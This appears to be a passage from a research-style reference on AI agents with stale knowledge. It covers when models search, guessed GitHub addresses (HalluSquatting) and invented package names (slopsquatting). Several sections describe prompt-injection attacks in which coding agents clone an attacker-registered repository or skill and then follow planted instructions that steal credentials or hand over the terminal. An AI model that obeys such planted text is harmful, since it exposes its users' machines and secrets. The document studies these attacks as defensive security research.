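Wired called the wrong answers expected behaviour for models with old training data. The Tow Center, a research centre for digital journalism at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). On 5 January it put Wired's question to ChatGPT again, which this time searched and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center argued that if the September 2024 cutoff had been the cause, the answers would have been consistently out of date. It blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search, and called the failure a product defect because the companies advertise web search as how their services stay current.

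Searching takes time and computing power, so these services don't do it for every question. Automatic systems select which questions need it, and the companies don't disclose how. A Perplexity spokesman told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", so it spent fewer resources on it. If so, that answer was due to a filter and had little to do with the date the model assumed.

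The Tow Center's repeat test is suggestive, but more than one thing had changed since the first test. By 5 January a search could find far more news reports, and OpenAI may have adjusted the service after the bad publicity. Chatbots' answers also vary from one attempt to the next. A reader's comment on Slashdot reported that ChatGPT gave an up-to-date answer on the afternoon of the raid, which leaves a little less time for the news coverage or the service to have changed. However, Republic World (2026), a news site, reported on 5 January that ChatGPT had drawn on news reports in its answer but still called the capture speculative, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it.

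The two explanations are also compatible. No model could have had the raid in its weights that morning, so ChatGPT needed to search, and apparently it didn't. The Tow Center is right that the failure to search is the part a company can fix, since it can't retrain a model every few hours but can make it search more often. Even when no search is possible, as in Karpathy's conversation, a model can still say that it doesn't know. ChatGPT's flat denial was therefore a separate mistake from its apparent failure to search.

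Later measurements support the view that products differ greatly in how they decide to search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 real user questions to four models that could search. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok 4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%.

The developer's instructions explain part of such differences. Amani and colleagues took the search rules from the leaked system prompts of three OpenAI models and swapped them between the models. o4-mini searched on 634 of the 1,000 questions with its own rules and on 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's stricter rules. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own rules and on 169 with o4-mini's. The model itself mattered more than the instructions, so a company that deploys an agent can't rely on one line in the prompt to make it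 search.

Models do better when a question obviously concerns the present. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) uses 288 questions, such as who currently runs a certain company. All the answers had changed after the models' cutoffs. In runs from August 2026, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions. They got none right without searching.

But the models also searched for most of the questions that weren't about the present. Kale also asked 783 questions about dated facts from before the cutoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for 91% of the changed facts and, by Kale's counts, about 87% of the old ones. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 87.5% and about 78%. The searches for old facts were useful, since both models often got those facts wrong from memory. Still, the small gap suggests that the age of the models' knowledge had only a modest effect on whether they searched.

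All of these were questions asking for information. A request to install a tool or clone a repository contains no word like "currently", and an agent may search much less often before carrying it out.

### Old results in a long conversation

Even when an agent searches, the result can be out of date by the time the agent uses it. If it looks up a package's owner on Monday and installs the package on Thursday, an attacker may have taken over the package on Wednesday. To decide whether to search again, the agent has to track how much time has passed.

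Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a benchmark called TicToc to test this. It has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, ranging from archives that hardly change to stock prices that change by the second. In each conversation, the agent has already used a tool, and the user then asks something the old result could answer. The researchers made three versions of every conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which people were confident.

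A model's score was the average of two rates: how often it called the tool when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that always calls the tool gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

Without timestamps on the messages, models can't tell how much time has passed, and the best of 18 scored just above 55%. With timestamps, none reached 65%. Most models called tools more often when they saw timestamps, but they did so even in cases where people thought the old result was fine. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, as if they judged a result's age by the number of messages that followed it.

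Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts that the Qwen3 models wrote before answering contained a timestamp, which may help explain the weakness. Adding a line to the prompt that told models to be aware of elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training smaller models directly on people's choices produced large gains, so the weakness is probably not permanent. The 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might score higher.

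Newer models can still fail at the next step. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a record of an appointment, such as a medical check-up on 6 May, with notes on how to prepare. The user came back 30 or 120 days after the appointment and asked how to plan the evening. All five models tested had access to a clock, and the four that showed their reasoning checked the clock in 105 of 112 cases when the question left out the date.

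The researchers then looked at 346 answers from cases where those four models had the date. In 342 of them, the model noted in its reasoning that the appointment had passed. In 116 of those, it still told the user in its final answer to prepare for the appointment. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B produced 111 of these 116 errors, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none. When the software supplied the clock reading, the models treated the appointment as upcoming more often after a longer absence, in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days.

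Su and colleagues also tested how to present the date. Putting it in the user's message reduced the error from 71 to 28 of 118 matched cases. Stating that the appointment had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 of 123, but about half of the resulting answers suggested that the appointment had taken place, which nothing in the record showed. The conversations were artificial and in Chinese, and another language model did most of the scoring.

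In TicToc, by contrast, giving models the exact length of the gap barely improved their scores. The difference may be how much the model still has to work out. A model told that an appointment has passed already has the conclusion it needs, while one told that four hours have gone by must still judge whether that is a long time for a share price or a hotel booking. If so, the software around an agent should do more than print the date. It could state, for example, that the agent's knowledge of a package is 14 months old and needs checking.

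### When a search is worth its cost

A simple rule from decision theory describes what the agent should do. Let p be the chance that a stored fact has changed, L the loss from acting on it if it has, and c the cost of a search, in the same units as L. The agent should search when

p × L > c

If a fact has a half-life of 24 months and an agent's knowledge is a year old, the half-life formula gives a 29% chance that the fact has changed. Suppose relying on an outdated fact carries a loss of 50 and searching carries a loss of 1. The expected loss without a search is then 0.29 × 50 = 14.5, far more than the loss from searching, so the agent should search.

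The break-even point is p = c/L, or 2% in this example. The chance that a fact has changed reaches 2% about three weeks after the knowledge cutoff if the fact has a half-life of 24 months, and after three and a half months if the half-life is ten years. Nearly every model is released more than three and a half months after its cutoff.

At actual prices, the break-even point is even lower. Kale reports that OpenAI and Anthropic charge $10 per thousand searches, or one cent each. If a wrong package could cost a company $1,000 in stolen passwords, a search is worth its price if the chance of error is above one in 100,000. Delay and the cost of reading the results raise c, but probably not enough to make a search before an installation or a payment not worthwhile.

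For a free chatbot, the company pays for the search and the user bears most of the loss from a wrong answer. A company that looked only at its own costs would therefore make its chatbot search less often than the rule recommends.

The rule doesn't account for searches that fail to find the right answer. If a search succeeds 70% of the time, the expected benefit in the example falls from 14.5 to about 10, which still justifies searching. A search can also lead the agent to an attacker's page, and that risk should be weighed against the benefit. And p should cover every way the agent's answer could be wrong, including a bad guess about a product that appeared after the cutoff.

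The user's question can also be evidence that something has changed since the cutoff. Suppose, arbitrarily, that presidents have a half-life in office of five years. Fifteen months after its cutoff, ChatGPT should have put the chance that Venezuela had a new president at about 16%, even before reading the question. A user asking why the United States captured the old one should have raised that estimate considerably. The question was a good reason to search, but ChatGPT treated it as a sign that the user was confused.

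The rule's result depends on the assumed date, because p, the chance of change, grows with the time since the cutoff. If the agent in the first example thinks that only one month has passed, it will put p at 2.8% instead of 29%. It would still search if the loss were 50, but not if the loss were 20, because 0.028 × 20 is less than 1. With the correct p, the product is 0.29 × 20, or 5.8, so the agent should search.

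A model that assumes no time has passed sets p to zero, so its expected loss is zero whether L is 50 or 50 million, and it never searches. Warning such an agent that its task is important would raise L, but the agent still wouldn't search. Real models don't calculate this way, and the search rates that Kale measured show that they often look things up anyway. But an agent that follows the rule with the wrong date will skip the search most confidently for facts it learned just before its cutoff, because those seem only days old.

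## Wrong addresses for new software repositories

When a software project is newer than a model's training text, the model hasn't learned its address. An agent that needs the address must look it up or guess. In July 2026, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit published an experiment on these guesses. They call the attack that exploits such guesses HalluSquatting. SecurityWeek reported on the research on 10 July in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (2026).

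### The missing half of the address

On GitHub, where most public software projects keep their code, a repository's address consists of the name of the account that owns it followed by the name of the project. The fictional start-up behind Varnholt might keep its database tool at "varnholt-labs/varnholt". If a programmer tells an agent to "clone varnholt", the agent has to supply the account name.

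The project's name doesn't identify its owner, because any number of accounts can have a project called "varnholt". Account names are unique, but anyone can register one that isn't taken. If the agent guesses the address "varnholt/varnholt" and an attacker has registered the account "varnholt", the agent copies whatever the attacker put there.

An attacker can therefore exploit a wrong guess only if nobody has registered the account name in the address. The researchers checked every wrong address against GitHub to see whether the account name was unclaimed, the account existed but had no such project, or the address led to a real project that the user hadn't asked for.

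### Ten recent projects and five old ones

The main experiment used 15 popular projects, ten that appeared in 2025 and five from before 2019. The researchers gave six models only the name of each project and asked for the command to clone it. They repeated every request 100 times, for a total of 9,000 answers. They used the models' programming interfaces directly, without search tools or assistant software. When an answer contained several addresses, they counted the first, since a user would most likely run that one.

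| Model | Wrong address, recent projects | Wrong address, old projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3% | 0% |

On average, 92.4% of the addresses the models gave for recent projects were wrong, compared with 0.9% for old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never named the right owner in 100 attempts. The models also gave about 30 different addresses per pairing for recent projects, compared with 1.4 for old ones.

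Most of the wrong addresses would have been useless to an attacker. Many named a real account unrelated to the project, and a few contained only a placeholder such as "username". But in 1,602 of the 6,000 answers about recent projects, or 27%, the model named an account that did not exist and that anyone could have created. The rate ranged from under 3% to 58%, depending on the project.

For four of the ten recent projects, Claude Opus 4.5's most common answer was Anthropic's own GitHub account. This error is fairly safe because outsiders can't add a project to that account, so the command would normally fail. But if the owner of a real account happens to have a project with a similar name, the user gets the wrong code without any error message.

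### Age, fame and good guesses

The researchers attribute the gap between recent and old projects to training data, and report that the only projects a model got right were older than its cutoff. But the old and recent projects also differ in how many web pages link to them. The five old ones are among the most popular on GitHub, including a list of Python resources and a study plan for job interviews, and thousands of pages link to them. The recent ones were popular too, but had had only months to collect links.

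Testing models on an old but obscure project would separate the two explanations. If they also gave wrong owners for a 2017 project with a few hundred users, then much of the 92.4% would come from how rarely an address appears in the training text. Retraining on newer text would then fix only part of the problem.

Some evidence suggests that models also get addresses wrong for older material. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) put programming questions from Stack Overflow to four models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama 3.1 model. Depending on the model, between 5.8% and 18% of the GitHub accounts in the models' answers didn't exist. Li and Gao picked the Stack Overflow questions with the most answers, which tend to be about established technology, so the cutoff probably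 explains few of these errors. Some of the accounts may once have existed.

The best evidence for the cutoff's effect comes from comparing models on the same recent project. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right owner for a project called Archon in all 100 attempts, and the other five models never did. The owner's username has no connection with the project's name, so Opus 4.5 must have seen the address in training. For another project, UI-TARS Desktop, GPT-5.1 was wrong every time, while its successor GPT-5.2, which has a later cutoff, was right 98 times out of 100. GPT-5.2 may also be better at recalling rare facts, but a jump from 0 to 98 is hard to explain that way.

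Both projects date from early 2025, yet GPT-5.2 never found Archon's owner. So, as with news events, a project has to appear long enough before the cutoff for people to write about it online.

A correct answer can also be misleading, because the model may have guessed it from the repository's name. Opus 4.5 correctly named the owner of VoxCPM, a speech model from a research group called OpenBMB, in 77 of 100 attempts, GPT-5.2 in 45, Sonnet 4.5 in 35 and GPT-5.1 in one. OpenBMB also makes a family of models called MiniCPM, so a model that had never come across VoxCPM could work out the owner from the letters "CPM".

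The cutoff is probably the main reason for the errors on recent projects, but the difference between 92.4% and 0.9% overstates its effect by an unknown amount. A simple test would be to ask a model with a 2026 cutoff, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, about the same ten projects. If the cutoff caused the errors, these models should get most of the ten right and make errors on projects launched in autumn 2026.

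### Why different models make the same mistake

All six models sometimes used the project's name as its owner, as in "varnholt/varnholt". This answer appeared at least once in 40 of the 60 pairings and was the most common one in 15. The two GPT models gave it in 46% to 47% of their answers, the Gemini models in 15% to 38% and the Claude models in 10% to 16%.

The habit probably comes from real addresses. Many well-known projects have an account of their own name, such as the web frameworks Django, at "django/django", and Rails, at "rails/rails". For a model that has seen thousands of such addresses, the same pattern is a reasonable guess for a name it doesn't know. Django's developers own their account, but the makers of a project that became popular last month may never have opened an account in its name.

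In the invented example at the start, the attacker had to ask a model 200 times to find out which package name it would guess. A common guess for a new repository's address follows from the project's name alone, so an attacker or the project's makers can predict it without asking a model.

To measure how far the models agreed, the researchers took each address's share of a model's answers and averaged it over the six models:

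score = (share₁ + share₂ + … + share₆) / 6

If one model gives an address every time and the others never do, that address scores one sixth, or about 17%. For five of the ten recent projects, the highest-scoring address was available to register and scored between 23% and 35%. No single model could have produced scores that high, so at least two models must have given the same wrong address in each case.

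Li and Gao came to nearly the opposite conclusion. On average, fewer than 1% of the invented GitHub accounts in their experiment overlapped between models, and they suggested that such inventions are specific to each model. The task explains part of the difference. Models answering a general programming question can recommend any project, so they are unlikely to invent the same account. When models are asked to clone a named project, they only have to fill in the account, and they all work from the same project name.

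HalluSquatting reports 1,616 different addresses, of which only 18 were both free to register and given by two or more models. That is about 1%, close to Li and Gao's figure. But some of those 18 came up often, while most of the others were rare. A count of distinct addresses doesn't show how many agents will ask for each one, which is what matters to an attacker.

Another of the study's figures overstates the danger. In 12 of the 60 pairings, a single address made up at least 90% of the answers, and the researchers conclude that one registration could catch most requests in such cases. But three of those 12 addresses were correct, and several others belonged to existing accounts, including Anthropic's.

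### What happened inside coding assistants

Programmers mostly use these models through assistants that can search the web and run commands. The researchers repeated the test with two terminal assistants, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI. They recorded the clone command each assistant chose without letting the command run.

Gemini CLI, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched in only about 15% of 500 attempts on the recent projects. It produced a usable address in 57% of attempts, and 82% of those were wrong. In 26% of all attempts, it chose an address that an attacker could have registered. It gave a correct address only when it had searched.

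Cursor CLI did much better with most models. Four of the six, two from Google and two from OpenAI, searched in 59% to 99% of attempts and gave a wrong address in 1.5% to 8% of their answers. One of them, GPT-5.1, had been wrong 99.9% of the time without a search tool. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of attempts and made no errors in the 155 that produced an address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of attempts. It was right every time it searched and wrong the rest of the time, and its average error rate was 71.5%.

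A further 1,500 attempts in Cursor CLI, with three models and five recent projects, give the clearest picture of what a search is worth:

| | Correct address | Wrong address | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a web search | 877 | 62 | 93.4% |
| Without a web search | 4 | 438 | 0.9% |

This isn't a controlled experiment, because the models chose when to search and might have done so mainly when the answer was easy to find. But models with no search tool had almost always failed on the same kinds of request, so searching very likely caused the improvement.

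The overall error rate then depends almost entirely on how often the agent searches. If s is the share of attempts with a search, the error rate is

s × 6.6% + (1 − s) × 99.1%

The assistants searched in 68% of the attempts that produced an address, which gives an overall error rate of 36%. If they had searched in 95%, and searching had worked equally well in the extra cases, the error rate would have been 11%. More than half of the remaining errors would then have come from searches that found the wrong project.

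One of the five projects was hard to find even with a search, because other projects have the same name. When told to clone it, Gemini 3 Flash in Cursor CLI searched every time and still chose a wrong address in 55% of attempts. The user's request didn't contain enough information to identify the right project, so asking the user would have been better than choosing a search result.

Updates to the assistant's software can also change these rates within months. A January 2026 version of Cursor CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, searched in 5% to 15% of attempts to clone one popular project and never found the right address. The April version, running the same model with the same cutoff, searched in 95% of attempts when told to clone the project, and its error rate was under 6%.

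### How the wording changed the search rate

The researchers also tried nine ways of asking for that project in the April version of Cursor CLI, 20 times each with three models. The table shows five of the nine, with X in place of the project's name. Each cell gives how often the model searched, then how often the address was wrong.

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
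| "clone X" | 94%, 6% | 0%, 100% | 94%, 6% |
| "help me clone X" | 100%, 0% | 10%, 90% | 100%, 0% |
| "what's the git clone command for X" | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 5% |
| "write a shell command to clone X" | 40%, 60% | 85%, 15% | 47%, 53% |
| "print a shell command to clone X" | 10%, 90% | 80%, 20% | 0%, 100% |

GPT-5.2 searched nearly every time when asked to "clone" a repository, but never when asked to "print a shell command to clone" it. All five requests need the same fact, which is equally likely to be missing from the model's weights however the user asks. A model that based its searches on the chance of error and the effort of searching would search equally often for each request.

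Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 searched when told to clone the project but mostly didn't when asked to write out the command. Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite. Gemini and GPT-5.2 may have skipped the search because writing a line of text doesn't seem to require tools, but that can't explain Sonnet's behavior.

Direct questions worked best for this project and most of the others. This fits the earlier evidence that models readily search when asked about the present. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the most of the four models that Amani and colleagues tested on users' questions, but the earlier Sonnet 4.5 never searched when simply told to clone this project. Results from questions may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent responds to a user's orders.

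Results were similar but less extreme for four more recent projects. Gemini 3 Flash searched in nearly every attempt when told to "clone" and almost never when asked to "print a shell command". Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent. It always searched for Archon when told to clone it but never searched for two of the others, so the project's name can matter as much as the rest of the request. A company that tests its agent with one wording and one project could easily conclude that the agent always searches or never does.

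### From a wrong address to a compromised computer

To test whether a wrong address could be used in an attack, the researchers registered the one that models gave most often for a popular project with about 24,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Averaged over seven models in Cursor CLI, that address made up 51% of the answers and the correct one 24%. The researchers put a harmless copy of the real project there, so that anyone who arrived by mistake would still get working software. They added malicious instructions only to the copies on their own test machines, and deleted the repository at the end.

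They then asked six coding assistants (Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, GitHub's Copilot Chat and Cline) to clone the project 20 times each. All six sometimes fetched the researchers' repository, at rates from 20% to 65%. These rates are rough, since with 20 attempts, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

Once the files were on the machine, agents on several of the assistants followed the instructions in them and ran a script that collected fake passwords and sent them to a server the researchers controlled. Some assistants read the planted instructions right after cloning, and others only when the user asked an ordinary follow-up question, such as how to run the project. No assistant refused because of what the files contained, even when the planted text was crude enough for a simple scanner to spot.

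This is a prompt injection, but the text reaches the agent in an unusual way. An attacker normally has to send the text to the victim, for instance in an email, or hope that an agent opens a certain web page. Here, many agents guess the same wrong address and fetch the text themselves. SecurityWeek therefore describes the technique as a way to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control.

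The researchers did not build one, and their results don't show how large it could get, which depends on how often people ask for a new project by name alone. A programmer who has just read about a project may well paste in the full address from its page, so the agent would not have to guess it. The public copy was harmless, so GitHub's malware checks had nothing to detect. A real attacker would have to get past those checks, though the researchers cite other work suggesting that this is not very hard.

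### Skills installed under the wrong name

The researchers tested a second task, in which an agent installs an add-on by name. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that users can extend with "skills", folders of instructions and code from a marketplace called ClawHub. Each skill has a display name for people and a separate identifier for installation. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the agent has to work out the identifier.

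The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 14 skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts, the agent requested an identifier that was free on ClawHub until the researchers claimed it. They also tested three other models on one of the marketplace's most popular skills. None of the four models installed the right skill, and they chose the same wrong identifier in 38 of 40 attempts. Two other assistants that use ClawHub made the same kinds of mistake.

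For half of the skills, the agent dropped or changed a word. When asked for an imaginary "skill gardener", it typically requested "gardener". The model wasn't missing any knowledge, because the user had supplied the whole name. The researchers suspected that models treat "skill" as filler because the word appears so often in the installation guide that ClawHub gives agents to read with each request.

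They tested this by giving the guide directly to six chat models and asking what command an assistant should run. The models dropped the word in 48 of 60 answers. When the researchers replaced "skill" with other words throughout the guide, the number fell to 17. Ten of those 17 came from Claude Opus 4.6, which dropped the word every time with both versions, so the guide doesn't fully explain the error.

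For the other seven skills, the display name and the identifier didn't match. A skill shown to users as "Weather Report Helper" might have the identifier "wx-helper", and an agent that converts the display name in the obvious way would ask for "weather-report-helper". A model could in principle learn the right identifier from newer training text, but it would still guess wrong if it knew only the current display name. The agent needs to look up the listing, and even that can fail. For three skills with Chinese documentation, ClawHub's first ten results for an English request didn't include the correct skill.

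By the retraining test, the dropped words are not cutoff errors, and the mismatched names are at most partly cutoff errors. SecurityWeek gives peak error rates of 85% for cloning and 100% for skills as examples of the same tendency to hallucinate. The 85% is the study's headline figure, although the average in its main experiment was higher. Both kinds of error are alike for an attacker, since they lead agents to a name that somebody else can claim. But shortening the time between a model's cutoff and its release would reduce only the cloning errors.

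The skills were also dangerous once installed. The researchers added hidden malicious code to one and ran it on their own machines with several combinations of assistant and model. The skill leaked the user's conversation every time and handed over control of the terminal in 88% of attempts. The exception was OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the only combination that read all of the skill's scripts before running them. It sometimes refused, and the takeover succeeded in four attempts out of ten.

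### How the companies responded

The researchers told the affected companies before publishing and, as SecurityWeek reports, held back details that attackers could directly reuse. Most of the companies that replied said the problem was outside the scope of their security programmes.

GitHub replied in February 2026 that its site is meant to let people create repositories under available names, and that the risk comes from language models and the assistants built on them. Cursor said in March that its rewards for bug reports exclude prompt injection, which it considers to include asking an agent to clone an untrusted repository. Anthropic said in May that the report concerned model output in other companies' products, and referred the researchers to a separate address for problems with model behaviour. The researchers had received no reply from that address when they wrote up the study. OpenAI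 also excluded the content of model responses, and OpenClaw said that a user who installs a skill has chosen to trust it.

Each of these answers is defensible for one product. GitHub can't know which account an agent meant to visit, and Anthropic doesn't decide when Cursor searches. But together they leave nobody clearly responsible for the wrong guess, even though the model's developer, the assistant's maker and the hosting site could each have prevented the attack in the researchers' tests.

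Some companies did plan to act. Google filed a bug with the product's team but didn't promise a fix, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other safeguards. ClawHub, which gave the fullest reply, agreed that wrong identifiers are a real risk but noted that an attacker would also have to get a malicious skill past its automated security checks. It was considering reserving the names that agents are most likely to guess, examining new skills with similar names more strictly, and making agents confirm a skill's listing before installing it.

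## Invented package names and addresses that changed owners

An agent needs both the right account and the right project name to clone a repository, but a package often has only one name. A slopsquatter, an attacker who registers package names that models invent, then has only that name to register. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word "slopsquatting" in its reference list to Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation, and says that Andrew Nesbitt popularised it on the social network Mastodon.

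### From an invented name to running code

Joseph Spracklen and colleagues described the threat in a 2025 study, and Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, divides it into six steps. The attacker asks one or more models many programming questions and records the name of every package in the answers that doesn't exist. The attacker then uploads a malicious package under each of those names. Later, a programmer asks the same model, or a related one, a similar question, and the model answers with code that includes one of the invented names. The programmer's package manager finds that name on the registry and installs the package, which runs the attacker's code.

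The attacker never contacts the victim. Anyone with an email address can upload to PyPI or npm for free, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. The remaining cost is querying the models, and Churilov spent roughly $1,160 to collect about 200,000 answers.

A package called "clerk-next-fix-auth-protection", which appeared on npm in July 2026, shows what the last step can look like. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the package's only function was to send the user's name, the computer's name and the current folder to an anonymous web address when installed. Nobody has publicly established who uploaded it or whether a model ever suggested the name.

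Agents make such attacks worse, *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) argues, because nobody glances at the name before the installation.

### Invention rates in 2024 and 2026

Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released up to mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

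In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, once each, and got 199,840 answers. The prompts were programming questions from Stack Overflow and questions written by a language model, half about Python and half about JavaScript. The models had no search tools.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
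| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes out worst by mentions and best by answers, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

These figures come from the paper's fourth version, of November 2026, and replace higher ones. The earlier versions compared names with out-of-date lists of packages and also counted correct code as errors. Python programmers install a package called "opencv-python", for example, but load it with "import cv2". A program that looks for "cv2" in a list of packages may wrongly count it as invented. For the new version, Churilov looked up every name on the live registries in two rounds and excluded the import names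 of known packages. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

The 2026 rates look slightly better than the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%, but nobody has corrected that average in the same way. With the earlier method, which relied on Spracklen's own package lists, the five models' rates ranged from 4.6% to 6.1%, so commercial models may not have improved. Churilov also found that open models had caught up, but tested only one, DeepSeek V3.2, and warned that smaller ones may still be as bad as in 2024.

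Agents with tools probably do better than the table suggests. The security company TrendAI says in *Slopsquatting* that advanced coding agents use extra reasoning and tools to catch invented packages. This fits the much lower error rates of assistants that searched for repository addresses.

### The 104 names that all five models invent

The five models invented 2,282 different names, and 104 of these came from all five. Those 104 are under 5% of the names but 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of these 104 names could reach customers of four companies.

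However, many of the 104 names are unavailable to attackers. Four begin with "@ember/", an npm prefix that belongs to the makers of the Ember web framework, so nobody else can publish under it. Socket, a security company, judged the other 12 npm names available. PyPI bans some names and treats certain spellings as identical, and its security team found that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names on an earlier, longer list. Together, these 53 available names are around 40% of the earlier list.

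Each shared name is also fairly rare, appearing on average about 26 times in the whole experiment, or once in 7,700 answers. In the repository experiment, by contrast, a single wrong address made up half of the answers about one project, because every request named that project. A slopsquatter has to wait for someone to ask a question that produces the invented name. If people asked these models a million similar questions a day, an average shared name would appear about 130 times, and only some of those answers would lead to an installation.

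### Few of these names are out of date

The prompts were public by January 2025, and Claude Haiku 4.5's training data runs to July 2025. The model's errors therefore mostly involve software that existed before its training cutoff.

Together, the two studies also approximate the retraining test described at the start of this reference. Churilov asked the same questions of models trained on newer text, and the best of them did about as well as the best model of 2024. If old training text had caused most of the errors, the error rate should have dropped.

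Newer topics produced somewhat more errors. Each group of prompts has two parts, labelled AT and LY, apparently for "all time" and "last year". Across the five models, the share of invented names rose from 2.28% in AT to 3.10% in LY on the Stack Overflow questions, and from 4.79% to 5.44% on the machine-written ones. Both increases are under one percentage point, whereas recent and old repositories differed by more than 90 points. Even the "last year" topics were over a year old in April 2026, so programmers had time to write about them.

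Garbled or misapplied names seem to be more common than outdated ones. Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ from a registered package by a single character, and those 54 make up 58% of the shared mentions. Some of these near matches could be chance, since PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. Churilov suggests that models also pick up informal package names from tutorials and extend naming patterns too far. Ember's modules, for instance, have names that look like separate packages, but the modules come only as part of the main package. Newer training text would contain the same informal names and naming patterns.

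Churilov separately counted the names that had once belonged to real packages and found only 38, including those of packages that their owners withdrew and malware that the registries removed. The true number is probably higher, because a harmless Python project that its owner deleted without trace would look as if it had never existed.

Staleness therefore explains little of the 3.6–5.0%. But the test has no questions about tools launched in 2026, where the cutoff should matter most. A model asked how to install Varnholt, the fictional database tool, would have to guess, and the repository results suggest it would be wrong far more than 5% of the time, at least if the package's name differs from the product's.

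### Six months of registrations

Churilov privately sent the list of shared names to PyPI and Socket on 29 April 2026 and published it by mistake the next day. It stayed online until November. Earlier versions of the paper also printed a few of the names. These disclosures made it possible to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

Within about six months, someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in both cases. The main test compared the published names with similar unpublished ones that exactly four of the models had invented. In that test, people had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

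With so few names, the test could only have picked up a large effect. It had a good chance of detecting a rise from 1% to about 10.5%, but not a much smaller one. Few people seem to have seen the list, since the archive that held it had only 20 downloads. If outsiders could register only around 40% of the names, they could not have bought most of the published group however widely the list had spread. An attacker also doesn't need a published list, because anyone can get the names by prompting the models.

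It's also unclear whether the 1% were registered because language models invented the names. Programmers register short, obvious names every day, and the study has no comparison group of plausible names that no model invented. Churilov found malware in the record of one of the 25 registered packages. Two others were empty, and nobody inspected the contents of the remaining 22. The share of invented names that attackers took over in those six months is therefore between 0.04% and 1%.

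The models suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the experiment. npm has replaced 13 of those packages with harmless placeholders that it controls, and PyPI has removed the other ten. Criminals have long registered misspellings of popular packages to catch human typing errors, and models make some of the same mistakes, so the overlap doesn't show that the attackers used language models to find the names.

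Churilov concludes that slopsquatting remains economically viable. It is certainly cheap, but the low number of registrations suggests that few attackers have found it worth doing, perhaps because stealing a real maintainer's password reaches more victims. The danger to any one programmer who installs a suggested package is currently small, but it could grow quickly because only lack of interest keeps attackers from registering the names that are still free.

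### Why a name that exists proves little

About 99% of the invented package names in Churilov's experiment were not on the registry in November 2026. Checking that a name exists would have caught these, but trying to install them would have failed anyway. Someone had registered the other 1%, so they would have passed the check, and any attacker's package would have to be among them.

Suppose a share i of the packages that a model mentions are invented, and a share r of those invented mentions use a name that somebody has since registered. If every real package exists, the chance that a name is invented even though the check finds it is

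(i × r) / (i × r + 1 − i)

With i at 5% and r at 1%, the result is about 0.05%, or one name in 1,900. The value of r depends on what attackers do. If they registered enough of the common invented names to cover 20% of the invented mentions, the result would rise to about 1%, even with the same model and the same check.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tried to measure how often checking that a package exists is not enough. They gave small open models 300 programming requests, about a third of which were meant to provoke invented names. Their software raised 179 alarms. In 89 cases the package didn't exist, and in the other 90 it did but a second program flagged it as suspicious, so an existence check alone would have missed half the cases.

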